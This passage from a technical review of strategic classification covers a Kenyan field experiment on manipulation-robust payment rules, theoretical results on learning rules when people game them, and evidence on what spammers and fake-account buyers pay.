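The choice of traits may also have favored the robust rules. Halfway through the study, the researchers chose which traits to test, partly based on whether the two methods produced sufficiently different rules. This criterion wasn't in their preregistered plan. It was a sensible use of a limited budget, since testing two nearly identical rules would be uninformative. But as they acknowledge, it tends to select traits whose rules are sensitive to manipulation, so the average gain over all the traits a lender might care about could be smaller.

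The rules in the experiment were also not exactly the ones the final model recommends. The researchers had no time to pause between stages, and later found that their cost estimates didn't fit the data as well as they could have and that a formula for the differences between people contained a mistake. By their calculation, the median robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected rule.

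### How much the experiment can show

Participants had little to gain from manipulation. By the cost estimates in the table, a typical person facing the standard income rule would send 11 fewer texts and make one extra call, and would earn about 5 cents more. The average payment under that rule was $3.34. Weekly payments were close in size to the small loans that digital lenders offered, but a person could affect only a small part of the payment at a reasonable cost.

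The rules also predicted poorly even without manipulation. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. For intelligence, the correct payment was $10 for people who scored above the median on a puzzle test and nothing for the others. Paying everybody $5 would give an error of about $5.00, barely more than the standard rule's expected error of $4.97 without manipulation. Weak predictors get small weights, which give people little reason to manipulate. A lender with years of repayment data would probably find stronger predictors and give them larger weights, which would quickly increase the noise from manipulation.

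All the rules were linear and used at most three behaviors, so the results are a poor guide to how people would respond to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The participants were also ordinary phone users whom the researchers had invited to try to game the rules. They risked no penalty and had less than a week to work out each challenge. Someone who commits fraud for a living would have more time and could spread the cost of a new trick over many applications.

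Higher stakes and more practice would probably increase manipulation, which would make robust rules more valuable. But they would also change manipulation costs, so a rule built on the Kenyan estimates might underestimate what people can do.

### What the cost model got wrong

The model predicted an error of $7.78 for disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. It overestimated the damage from disclosure by a factor of nearly five. Its prediction for the robust rules was much closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. That prediction was easier to make, because the robust rules gave little weight to anything easy to change and so left little manipulation to predict.

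The forecasts depend heavily on how much people differ in gaming ability, which is harder to measure than the average cost. A participant who seems to be an expert manipulator may only have had an unusually busy week. Björkegren and colleagues therefore shrink the measured differences by a factor φ. If φ is zero, their model predicts which disclosed rules will have large errors no better than a model that assumes behavior stays fixed. If φ is too large, it predicts them worse than the fixed-behavior model does.

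At first the researchers had no data for choosing φ. They set it high enough for the robust rules to differ noticeably from the standard ones, and mostly kept that setting after checking it against the early results. The value of φ, which influenced the robust rules more than any other number, was therefore partly a judgment call.

In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues suggest that precise costs may not be essential, because their method works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation. This is plausible for a payment formula, because using the robust rules would have increased the error by only 8 cents if nobody had manipulated anything.

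A decision maker who raises a threshold by the expected amount of manipulation needs an accurate estimate of manipulation costs, whereas a rough estimate is enough for reducing the weight on features that are easy to manipulate. For example, a school that overestimates how far applicants can raise their scores will set its threshold too high and reject qualified applicants.

Measured costs can also help judge other defenses. Björkegren and colleagues used their cost estimates to simulate a policymaker who keeps refitting a standard rule. The refitted rule performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule had before any retraining.

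### Asking people instead

Most decision makers cannot afford an experiment that pays more than a thousand people for months, so the researchers tested whether a survey could replace it. They asked 13 experts and 158 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. For example, they told respondents that a typical person sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if paid 2 cents for each. To encourage accuracy, they paid workers a bonus for each prediction within 25% of the experimental result and gave the most accurate expert $50.

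The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs, so respondents had some idea of which behaviors are easier to change, but much less idea of how large the differences are. For seven behaviors that appear in the income and intelligence rules, the survey costs range from 3.8 to 5.9, while the measured costs range from 0.035 to 3.47. The survey cost of sending a text is about a hundred times the measured cost.

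Björkegren and colleagues write that respondents generally predicted lower costs than the experiment found, but for all seven of these behaviors respondents predicted higher costs. Both can be true because the predicted costs lie in a narrow range, even for behaviors whose measured costs run into the thousands or millions. Respondents therefore overestimated the cost of easy changes and underestimated the cost of hard ones.

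The way the researchers averaged the answers may have contributed. They divided the payment by the change each respondent expected, and treated any expected change below 0.001 as 0.001. A respondent who expected ten extra texts implied a cost per text of a tenth of the payment, and one who expected none implied a cost of a thousand times the payment. A few respondents who expected no change can dominate such an average. The median might have given more useful estimates.

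Even these poor estimates helped somewhat. In a simulation, a disclosed income rule built on the survey costs had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule built on measured costs. The survey costs therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement that measured costs gave. For intelligence, they made no difference. But the simulation used the same behavioral model that exaggerated the damage to standard rules, so the real benefit may well be smaller.

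A decision maker that already runs a scoring system can do better than a survey by varying the weights of its current rule slightly and at random, telling applicants which version they face, and seeing how their behavior changes. Each applicant needs to appear only once. When the researchers imitated this by keeping a single week of data from each participant, the cost estimates, averaged over many repetitions, were almost identical to the original ones. A lender would get only one such sample, so its estimates would be noisier. It would also have to explain to customers why they face different rules.

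### Whether people best respond

Knowing manipulation costs is enough to predict behavior only if people respond to a rule in the best way available to them. The Kenyan results fit this assumption loosely. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behavior were in the direction the rule rewarded, but only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. People who saw the standard income rule made 14 more calls and sent 18 fewer texts than in control weeks, while the formula implies one more call and 11 fewer texts. The margins of error are wide enough that these results are consistent with both the formula and no response at all.

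A payment formula can tolerate such vagueness because a participant's small mistake changes their pay only slightly. A yes-or-no decision is more sensitive. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that models combining a yes-or-no classifier with perfectly informed, perfectly rational agents make brittle predictions. In these models, the population's response jumps in ways that researchers often don't observe in real data. Stable classifiers can also cease to exist if any share of the population, however small, is not perfectly strategic.

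The school example shows how this happens. When every applicant responds, all thresholds from 0.60 to 0.70 are stable. Now suppose that 1% of applicants never inflate their scores. At a threshold of 0.60, the only applicants with scores between 0.50 and 0.60 are from this 1%, and all of those applicants are qualified. Judging by its data, the school could lower the threshold to 0.50 and admit them without making any new mistakes. But once it does, nearly everyone between 0.30 and 0.50 inflates their score to 0.50, and the school has reason to raise the threshold again. The same thing happens at every threshold between 0.50 and 0.70, and thresholds outside this range are also unstable.

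Small mistakes by applicants can also make the rule that is best in theory perform worse than another. Suppose each applicant misjudges the school's threshold by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction and aims for exactly the score that seems necessary. Half of them aim too low. With a threshold of 0.70, many qualified applicants fall just short, and the error rate rises from zero to about 11%. With a threshold of 0.50, unqualified applicants who aim too low miss it, and the error rate falls from 20% to about 9%. No other threshold has a lower error rate, and 0.50 also imposes no burden on qualified people.

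The example makes the strict threshold look somewhat worse than it is, because applicants who know they might be wrong would aim a little higher to be safe. But it illustrates why Jagadeesan and colleagues prefer a model of noisy response, in which each agent responds to a slightly distorted version of the classifier. The population's response then changes smoothly as the classifier changes. They show that this makes stable classifiers more robust to small departures from the model. They also show that the best rule under noisy response imposes a lower social burden than the best rule under exact response, and that assuming exact best response leads to the highest social burden within a broad class of assumptions about behavior.

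People's mistakes may also be systematic. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies agents who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. The paper's user studies support the idea that people have such biases.

Suppose a test counts for 80% of a grade and homework for 20%, and an hour of work raises either score by one point. A student who needs 4 more points overall can get them with 5 hours of work on the test. A student who splits the time equally between the two needs 8 hours, and may decide the work isn't worth it. This mistake helps the school if the student is unqualified, but hurts it if the student is qualified and the school set a strict threshold because it expected qualified people to reach it. Ebrahimi and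 colleagues likewise find that biased agents can leave a firm either better or worse off than rational ones would.

This makes it as important to measure how qualified people behave as how attackers behave. A defender who studies only known fraudsters will miss the behavior of qualified people.

### When agents can't see the rule

Hiding a rule can deliberately cause such mistakes. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme and colleagues study agents who must learn a hidden classifier from examples. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra error from hiding a classifier designed for agents who know it, and give a condition under which this extra error is positive.

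Hiding the threshold can lead the school to make many errors if the threshold was set on the assumption that applicants will raise their scores to meet it. Suppose the hidden threshold is 0.70. If applicants guess 0.60 from past decisions, those who raise their scores stop at 0.60 and the school rejects them. All the qualified applicants between 0.50 and 0.70 lose their places, and the error rate is 20%. If applicants guess 0.80, those between 0.50 and 0.60 give up, and the error rate is 10%. A hidden threshold of 0.50, which makes no allowance for manipulation, would produce no errors if applicants didn't know what the school was measuring and so left their scores alone.

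In Kenya, even the robust rules did no worse when hidden, with a pooled error of $3.71, compared with $4.13 when disclosed. This is probably because their accuracy doesn't depend on manipulation. They give less weight to behaviors that people can change, so participants who don't change their behavior still get roughly the right payment.

Participants who couldn't see a rule often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the direction the rule rewarded. People who tried to look like high earners without knowing the formula made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average. The standard rule rewarded the opposite, though neither change was statistically significant.

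Uncertainty about a decision rule can discourage manipulation as well as misdirect it. Björkegren and colleagues note that if people care only about their average gain, uncertainty about the rule's weights makes no difference as long as their guesses are right on average. If they dislike risk, a vaguer rule gives them less reason to make an effort that may not benefit them. A decision maker could exploit this by deliberately obscuring the rule, but that would defeat the purpose of transparency, since people would not know how they are judged.

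The experiment also tested hidden rules under conditions that made them easy to keep secret. The researchers never gave a participant a hidden challenge for a trait after a disclosed challenge for the same trait, and nobody had months to study the payments. Real lenders can't rely on these conditions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a scam artist who spent several months testing a phone-based lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out how its algorithm approved loans, and took $30,000 in one day.

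## Whether the right rule can be learned, and who moves first

A decision maker who knows what manipulation costs still has to learn a good rule from a limited number of examples. Depending on the kind of rule, this can be easier, equally hard, or harder against attackers with limited goals than against an opponent who wants to cause any kind of error.

### Counting patterns of decisions

The usual measure of difficulty is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of candidate rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. A large enough sample guarantees a rule close to the best candidate if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

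Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC dimension in the same way, but count the decisions that agents receive after responding. If this dimension is d, the decision maker can simulate each agent's response to every candidate and pick the rule with the fewest errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's error rate is within ε of the best candidate's, given a sample of size

$$n=\frac{C\,\bigl[d+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr]}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

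where C is a constant. The proof treats the preference r, the value an agent places on acceptance, as one more feature, which turns the problem into an ordinary one. The sample must therefore contain each agent's preference and original features.

A single definition covers ordinary, strategic and adversarial classification, because each corresponds to different values of r. When r is 0 for everyone, the definition gives the ordinary VC dimension. When preferences are r and −r, it equals a measure that Cullina and colleagues had already defined for adversarial learning.

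Limited goals can make learning harder if agents differ in how much they want to be accepted. In an example by Sundaram and colleagues, there are n agents, and every possible group of them has its own badge and a candidate rule that accepts only agents wearing that badge. Agent i values acceptance at i and can buy a badge for i if it belongs to the badge's group, or for i + 1 if it doesn't. Each agent therefore buys a badge only if it belongs to the group, so the rules can produce every pattern of decisions and the dimension is n. If all agents valued acceptance equally, the dimension would be 1, because agents with low numbers could afford every badge and those with high numbers could afford none. The dimension is also 1 for an adversary with a fixed budget.

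Separable costs, which Hardt and colleagues assumed in their 2016 algorithm, keep the dimension at 2 or less, however complicated the candidate rules are. Under these costs, an agent with a larger budget can reach everything that an agent with a smaller one can. Suppose two agents both want acceptance. Any rule that accepts the one with the smaller budget also accepts the other, who can move to the same place. The same argument applies to two agents who both want rejection. Among any three agents, at least two want the same decision, so no set of rules can produce every pattern of decisions for three agents.

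This argument fails if some agents don't care about the decision, because they stay where they are and the dimension is then at least as large as the ordinary one. Separable costs therefore simplify learning only if honest people respond to the rule too.

For linear classifiers, preferences make no difference to the dimension. With d features, the ordinary VC dimension is d + 1. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic dimension is the same for any bounded range of preferences, if the cost is a norm, meaning a distance that depends only on the direction and length of the move. With suitably scaled weights w and constant b, an agent with preference r ends up accepted exactly when

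$$w\cdot x+b\ge -r$$

The preference only shifts the agent's score by a known amount. This also covers people who find all manipulation easier than others do, like the participants in Kenya with high gaming ability, because halving all of a person's costs has the same effect as doubling the value of acceptance.

The result changes if people differ in which changes they find easy. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic dimension of linear classifiers is then infinite, even with two features and when everyone wants acceptance equally. Their construction puts n agents at the same spot and marks 2ⁿ points on a circle around them, one for each possible group of agents. Agent i can reach a polygon whose corners are the points for the groups that include i, plus their mirror images. A straight line can separate any marked point from all the others. If the classifier accepts only the point's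 side of that line, the agents who can reach it are exactly the members of that point's group.

### A simple class that agents make unlearnable

Learning can also fail when everyone has the same costs. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, study agents with a single feature who all want acceptance and can all move the same distance. They construct a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1 that becomes unlearnable once agents respond.

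In a version with three agents, the agents start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each can move by up to ⅓. Each group of agents has its own rule, and the decimals of the numbers that the rule accepts encode which agents are in the group.

| Group | Feature values the rule accepts | Agents accepted after responding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.101 and 3.101 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.011 and 3.011 | 2 and 3 |
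| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.111, 2.111 and 3.111 | 1, 2 and 3 |

*Four of the eight rules in a three-agent version of the construction by Filmus and colleagues.*

If nobody moves, no two rules accept the same number, so a single correctly labeled positive example identifies the rule. When agents can move, agent 1 can reach 1.1, 1.101 and 1.111, so every rule whose group includes agent 1 accepts it. The rules can therefore produce all eight patterns. With 20 agents there are over a million patterns. Filmus and colleagues combine such constructions into one set of rules whose dimension is infinite for every positive reach.

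As they note, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already used this coding idea to show a similar failure in adversarial learning. Giving the attacker a single goal therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Learnability returns if fixed formulas that use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the agents' reach. After agents respond, a rule accepts an agent starting at x if there is some point the agent can reach that the original rule accepts. Adding "there is some point" to such a formula gives another formula of the same kind, and these formulas can't describe sets that repeat a pattern endlessly. Filmus and colleagues prove that the resulting rules always have a finite VC dimension. If a perfect rule exists and the rules have k adjustable parameters, the number of examples needed for a small error ε grows roughly as k·ln(1/ε)/ε.

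The condition covers linear and polynomial classifiers, decision trees of limited depth, and neural networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions. Reach can follow most common distance measures and can depend on an agent's resources. It can't be periodic, which rules out cases where an agent at x can move to any y for which the sine of y − x is close to zero. The general theorem leaves one constant in the sample size unspecified, but explicit bounds exist for many cases, including those where all the formulas are polynomial.

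The condition is mild enough that the failure is unlikely to affect a real classifier, since nobody would choose rules that encode a list of names in their decimals. But the example shows that rules that are easy to learn from fixed data can become hard to learn when people can make small changes.

### Learning from agents who respond each round

These results assume that the decision maker has data from before any manipulation. A working spam filter receives spam only after spammers have adapted it to the filter. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner in this position. In each round the learner deploys a classifier, one agent responds, and the learner sees the altered features and then the true label. It never sees the original features or the agent's cost function, which may differ from agent to agent.

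They judge the learner by its Stackelberg regret. Let x̂ₜ(f) be the features that agent t would present to classifier f. After n rounds with classifiers f₁ to fₙ, the regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f_t(\hat x_t(f_t)),\,y_t\bigr)\;-\;\min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f(\hat x_t(f)),\,y_t\bigr)$$

In the second sum, agents respond to the alternative classifier. Ordinary regret, which Farina and Perdomo used to find stable mixtures, evaluates the alternative on the data that actually arrived. A school that stays at its stable threshold of 0.60 has no ordinary regret, but its Stackelberg regret grows by one error for every ten applicants, because a threshold of 0.70 would have produced no errors.

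Dong and colleagues assume that only agents who deserve rejection manipulate. They point out that the best rule might otherwise work only if honest senders also disguised their emails to get past the filter. An agent wants the highest score it can get, net of cost, under a linear classifier with weights β. The cost must depend only on the change in features and meet three conditions:

- Every change costs something.
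- The cost is convex, so the cost of a change halfway between two others is at most the average of their costs.
- Doubling a change more than doubles its cost, by the same factor every time.

Squared distance meets all three conditions. If the cost is half the squared distance, a spammer's best response is to shift its features by β, which raises its score from β·x to β·x + ‖β‖². The new score is a convex function of β, and Dong and colleagues prove that the learner's total loss is also convex for two standard loss functions. The learner can therefore improve step by step without getting stuck at a poor local solution. The third condition rules out plain distance as a cost, because each step would bring the same net gain or loss as the last, so an agent would either stay put or move without limit.

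The learner still needs to know which way to adjust the weights, and it can't calculate how a spammer with unknown costs would respond to different ones. The algorithm therefore deploys the current weights plus a small random change, and uses the resulting loss to estimate the slope. With one weight, it tries β + δ or β − δ with equal probability. It multiplies the loss by 1/δ in the first case and by −1/δ in the second. On average this gives

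$$\frac{\ell(\beta+\delta)-\ell(\beta-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

which is approximately the slope of the loss at β, including the effect of the spammer's response. If the label reveals an honest sender, the learner can calculate the slope directly, since that sender would have sent the same message to any filter.

With no strategic agents, total regret grows as √n, so halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. If a fixed share of agents are strategic, it grows as n^(3/4), and halving the average takes 16 times as many. The method needs much less information than committing first, but it learns slowly. Sundaram and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to losses that simply count errors, so it doesn't cover applicants who care only whether they pass.

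### Mistakes in yes-or-no decisions

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) counts errors but assumes that the learner knows the manipulation graph, which shows every change an agent could make. The important quantity is Δ, the largest number of alternatives open to any agent.

When nobody manipulates and one candidate rule is perfect, a learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and discard those that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that starts with 1,000 makes at most nine mistakes.

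Ahmadi and colleagues show that this method can fail forever against strategic agents. Suppose borrowers can make only one change, either opening one of ten kinds of account or closing one they have. There are ten candidate rules, and each accepts only holders of a different kind of account. A qualified borrower with no account applies every day. Each account satisfies only one rule, so the majority rejects everybody, and the borrower has no reason to open one. The lender is wrong to reject this borrower, but each rule used alone would have been right, because the borrower would have opened the account it required. The lender therefore can't discard any of the rules and repeats the mistake the next day.

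Their solution is to accept any features that at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates accept. If this lets in an unqualified agent, the learner discards every candidate that accepts the features it saw. If it rejects a qualified agent, that agent must have found nothing acceptable among its original features and at most Δ alternatives. Fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidates accept any one of these, so at least 1/(Δ + 2) reject them all, and the learner discards those. Every mistake therefore eliminates at least that share of the candidates, and the total is at most

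$$(\Delta+2)\,\ln|H|$$

where |H| is the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates and ten alternatives, this allows up to 82 mistakes instead of nine.

Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a learner who makes no random choices can't avoid this dependence on Δ. Some sequence of agents forces the learner to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes, even though one candidate is perfect. If the best candidate makes some mistakes, the learner can be forced to make Δ times as many. Reducing the number of changes open to attackers therefore makes learning easier.

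Agents can keep manipulating even when the learner makes few mistakes. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, study linear classifiers when the cost of manipulation is a known distance and a clear gap separates the two classes. An earlier algorithm, the strategic perceptron, makes finitely many mistakes in this setting, but Shen and colleagues show that it can cause infinitely many manipulations. Their own algorithms search for the classifier with the widest gap on either side and limit both mistakes and manipulations.

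### What randomization changes

The lender with ten rules can do better by choosing one at random each day. If it announces the choice before people apply, the qualified borrower opens the right account and always gets the loan. An unqualified borrower who already has one kind of account gets the loan only when the lender picks that kind, one day in ten. If the lender keeps its choice secret until after people apply, the qualified borrower has to guess which account to open and gets the loan only one day in ten.

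Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this difference is general. If agents know only the probabilities, regret must in some cases grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. If agents see the chosen rule before they respond, regret can grow more slowly than T, so average regret per round falls toward zero. Revealing the random choice helps the learner here because qualified agents can then correct the learner's mistakes, whereas in ordinary online learning the learner benefits from hiding it.

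Hutton and colleagues improve on this with an algorithm that occasionally accepts everybody. In those rounds nobody needs to manipulate, so the learner sees the agent's original features and can discard every candidate that would have been wrong. In other rounds, it deploys a randomly chosen remaining candidate. This choice is probably wrong only if many candidates would be wrong about the agent, and in that case a round of accepting everybody would eliminate many of them. When one candidate is perfect, the expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of √(T·ln|H|), which doesn't depend on Δ.

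Hutton and colleagues also prove the first lower bound for randomized learners, which shows that this advantage is temporary. The bound depends on the Littlestone dimension D, the number of mistakes the best learner would make in the worst case if nobody manipulated. Ignoring constants, every learner can be forced to make the smaller of √(TD) and DΔ mistakes over T rounds. After about DΔ² rounds, randomization therefore no longer avoids the dependence on Δ. If D is 10, this takes about 1,000 rounds when Δ is 10 and about 10 million when Δ is 1,000.

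Randomization has a lasting benefit when no candidate rule is perfect. Hutton and colleagues use it to achieve regret on the order of √(T·ln|H|), which is the best possible rate even when nobody manipulates, so over enough rounds strategic behavior adds almost nothing to the learner's regret. They prove that the learner cannot reach this rate in general without deploying some rules from outside the candidate set, such as the one that accepts everybody.

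However, a lender that accepts everybody on random days must make loans to all applicants on those days, and an email provider must deliver all the spam. The learner also has to know which changes agents can make. Including some impossible changes is tolerable, since Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for deterministic learners who overestimate the graph. But if the learner doesn't know the manipulation structure, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, according to a result by Shao and colleagues that Hutton and colleagues cite.

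### How speed decides who leads

All these learners commit to a rule before the agent responds. This order makes sense only if agents see the rule and have time to react before it changes. If the school announces a threshold of 0.70 but applicants don't react, it wrongly rejects the 20% of them who started between 0.50 and 0.70.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of the two sides determines who leads. Suppose spammers change their emails once a week. If the provider replaces its filter only every few months, spammers do best by adapting to the current filter. If the provider retrains every few hours, it will replace the current filter before a new batch of emails has had much effect. Spammers then do best by choosing emails that will cause the retrained filter to let them through, which makes them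 the leaders. The paper cites research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson on ride-hailing drivers who did something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to react to the shortage, and coming back when fares had risen.

Let θ be the decision maker's model and μ the agents' combined behavior, with losses L(μ, θ) for the decision maker and R(μ, θ) for the agents. Write μ*(θ) and θ*(μ) for each side's best response to the other. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a decision maker who updates much more slowly than the agents can reach the solution of the problem on the left, and that one who updates much faster ends up at the solution of the problem on the right:

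$$\min_{\theta}\,L\bigl(\mu^*(\theta),\theta\bigr)\qquad\qquad\min_{\mu}\,R\bigl(\mu,\theta^*(\mu)\bigr)$$

The faster side has time to reach its best response between any two moves by the slower side. The slower side therefore learns from experience to expect a best response to each move, and chooses accordingly. The theorem requires a large difference in speed and agents whose average regret tends to zero. When the decision maker is the slower side, its loss must also be convex once the agents' responses are taken into account, and it uses the same kind of random trial changes as the algorithm by Dong and colleagues.

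In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower can respond to the leader's choice, as in rock, paper, scissors. In other games, either side may prefer either role. Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which both sides do better if the agents lead. A decision maker uses linear regression to predict an outcome, and agents can shift their features by up to B to raise their predictions. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1 and B is 3. If the decision maker leads, agents shift by 3, which adds 0.45 to its loss and raises the average prediction by 0.3. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the decision maker give their features less weight. This adds 0.25 to the loss and raises the average prediction by 0.5.

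The regression in this example has no constant term. If it had one, the decision maker could subtract the shift, as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician does, and neither order of play would cause any loss. But Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression where only agents with negative labels manipulate, and a constant term can't fully correct for that manipulation. In their simulations, both sides did better when the agents led, provided that agents could change their features a lot and positive labels were not too common. In other cases, the order made no difference.

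The agents also have to hold back together. In the regression example, an agent who shifts by 3 while everyone else shifts by 1 gains 1.5 instead of 0.5, and one agent's shift changes the model too little to deter it. If everyone reasons this way, they all shift by 3 and each gains only 0.3. Drivers who coordinate, or one spammer who sends much of the spam, can act as leaders, but thousands of unconnected applicants probably can't.

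Agents who do coordinate can also gain by moving first, at the decision maker's expense. Suppose the school can reset its threshold as soon as it sees the scores. Unqualified applicants between 0.40 and 0.50 agree to raise their scores to the same distance above 0.50 as they were below it, so that someone at 0.45 moves to 0.55. Nobody has to raise their score by more than 0.20. The school then sees equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants at every score from 0.50 to 0.60, so every threshold gives an error rate of at least 10%. If the school had committed to a threshold of 0.70 in advance, it would have made no errors.

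### When opponents adapt faster than the defender

A defender who redeploys more slowly than its opponents adapt has to lead. If a provider takes a month to replace a spam filter and spammers find a way around it in two days, then for most of that month the filter faces emails designed to beat it. Refitting to the latest data is the right policy for a follower, who can finish before opponents move again, but a slow defender who does this can get stuck, like the school at 0.60.

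A slow defender trying out different models has to wait until opponents have settled into a response before comparing error rates. If it measures too early, a new model will look better than it is. The wait need not always be long. Zrnic and colleagues show that a fixed number of updates by the opponents between deployments can be enough if the opponents improve steadily and start each time from where they left off.

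Finding the best model through trial deployments alone is rarely practical for such a defender. In the theorem by Zrnic and colleagues, the average excess loss shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of deployments, so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many deployments. A platform that replaces its model a few dozen times a year needs at least a rough estimate of how opponents will respond.

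The defender can also try to change the relative speeds. The scam artist who tested a phone-based lender for months with 30 SIM cards might have had to start over if the lender had changed its rule every few weeks. Limiting the number of attempts per account would also slow attackers, although it would do less against someone with many accounts.

Zrnic and colleagues assume that all agents adapt at the same speed, but people who attack a system for a living probably adapt faster than its ordinary users. This matters because the school's threshold of 0.70 works only if qualified applicants also raise their scores in time. If only the unqualified ones do, raising the threshold above 0.50 does not improve the school's accuracy.

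## Whether real attackers are limited by cost

The school's threshold of 0.70 works because unqualified applicants give up when a place costs more than it is worth. Attackers rarely disclose their finances, but researchers have estimated what some of them pay and earn. If the cost-based model describes these attackers, they should use the cheapest method that works, switch methods when its price rises, and stop when no method is profitable.

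### What spam earned

In 2008, researchers from UC San Diego and UC Berkeley took over a small part of Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. They changed the links in its messages to lead to copies of the advertised shops, where they could count purchases without completing them. The website CircleID reported that 350 million emails over 26 days produced 28 sales worth just over $2,700. Scaled up to the whole network, that would be about $7,000 a day, or $2.6 million a year. *Spam Not So Profitable?* (Goldman, 2009) gives the researchers' own annual estimate as about $3.5 million.

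A million emails therefore earned about $8, and a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have wiped out the revenue. Such a charge could probably deter spammers, but only if it fell on them. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) recounts an older proposal to make every sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that it wouldn't stop spam, because spammers could use other people's infected machines, and any puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden honest senders.

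Later research on the shops behind the spam found larger sums. CircleID (2012) lists monthly revenues from $560,000 to $2.4 million, which the researchers calculated by multiplying each shop's estimated number of orders by the average price. These are revenues, not profits, and they don't show how spammers would react to higher costs. The market in fake accounts is more informative about that.

### What fake accounts cost

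Most platforms verify new users by texting a code to a phone number, and vendors openly sell these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index of their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers found 17 vendors and picked the ten with the most traffic, and they calculate the index from four at a time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States. The researchers attributed high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

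These differences show that vendors pass their costs on, but not that buyers purchase fewer accounts in countries where they are expensive. Price changes before elections are better evidence that buyers respond to cost. A Facebook account registered in one country can post about politics in another, so a buyer can choose whichever is cheapest. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at one country needs local accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. We would expect this pattern if buyers best respond by choosing the cheapest account that suits their campaign.

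The listed price understates what an attacker pays for a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers pay for failures too, then at ten cents per attempt, a successful verification costs about 48 cents from the first provider and 11 cents from the second. The Jerusalem Post notes that platforms may also block an account after verification.

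An older study comes closer to showing how sellers react when a defender raises their costs. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy spent ten months studying the market for Google accounts. They bought 4,695 accounts and obtained a random sample of 300,000 more through Google. Prices fell by 30–40% while sellers were getting around phone verification with free internet phone numbers, then went back up after Google penalized registrations from the most abused providers. According to the paper's slides, one company had supplied the numbers for 80% of the accounts the researchers bought before the change, but only 12% of those they bought afterward. Sellers had moved to other suppliers, some of them new to the researchers. Maleki and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish why prices moved, but the results seem to fit agents who look for the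 cheapest route very closely.

Established accounts cost far more than new ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found a median price of $298 on Instagram, about 3,000 times the average price of verifying a new account there. These are asking prices, and buyers pay partly for the followers. Still, a classifier that gives weight to an account's history relies on something expensive for attackers to buy. At the cheap end, *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who hired online workers to create 2,290 YouTube accounts for about $252. Because real people made each account, methods that look for many accounts with a single creator would have missed them.

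| What the buyer gets | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-verified Google account, cheapest seller | 2013–14 | $0.085 |
| YouTube account made by a hired worker | 2018 or earlier | $0.11 |
| Phone verification, Russia | 2024–25 | $0.08 |
| Phone verification, United Kingdom | 2024–25 | $0.10 |
| Phone verification, United States | 2024–25 | $0.26 |
| Phone verification, Australia | 2024–25 | $3.24 |
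| Phone verification, Japan | 2024–25 | $4.93 |
| Established Instagram account | 2024 or earlier | $298 |
| Established TikTok account | 2024 or earlier | $755 |

*Prices of accounts and verifications, from Maleki and colleagues, A black market for upvotes and likes, the University of Cambridge and Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts. National figures are averages over platforms, and the last two rows are median asking prices.*

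### Songs that only bots play

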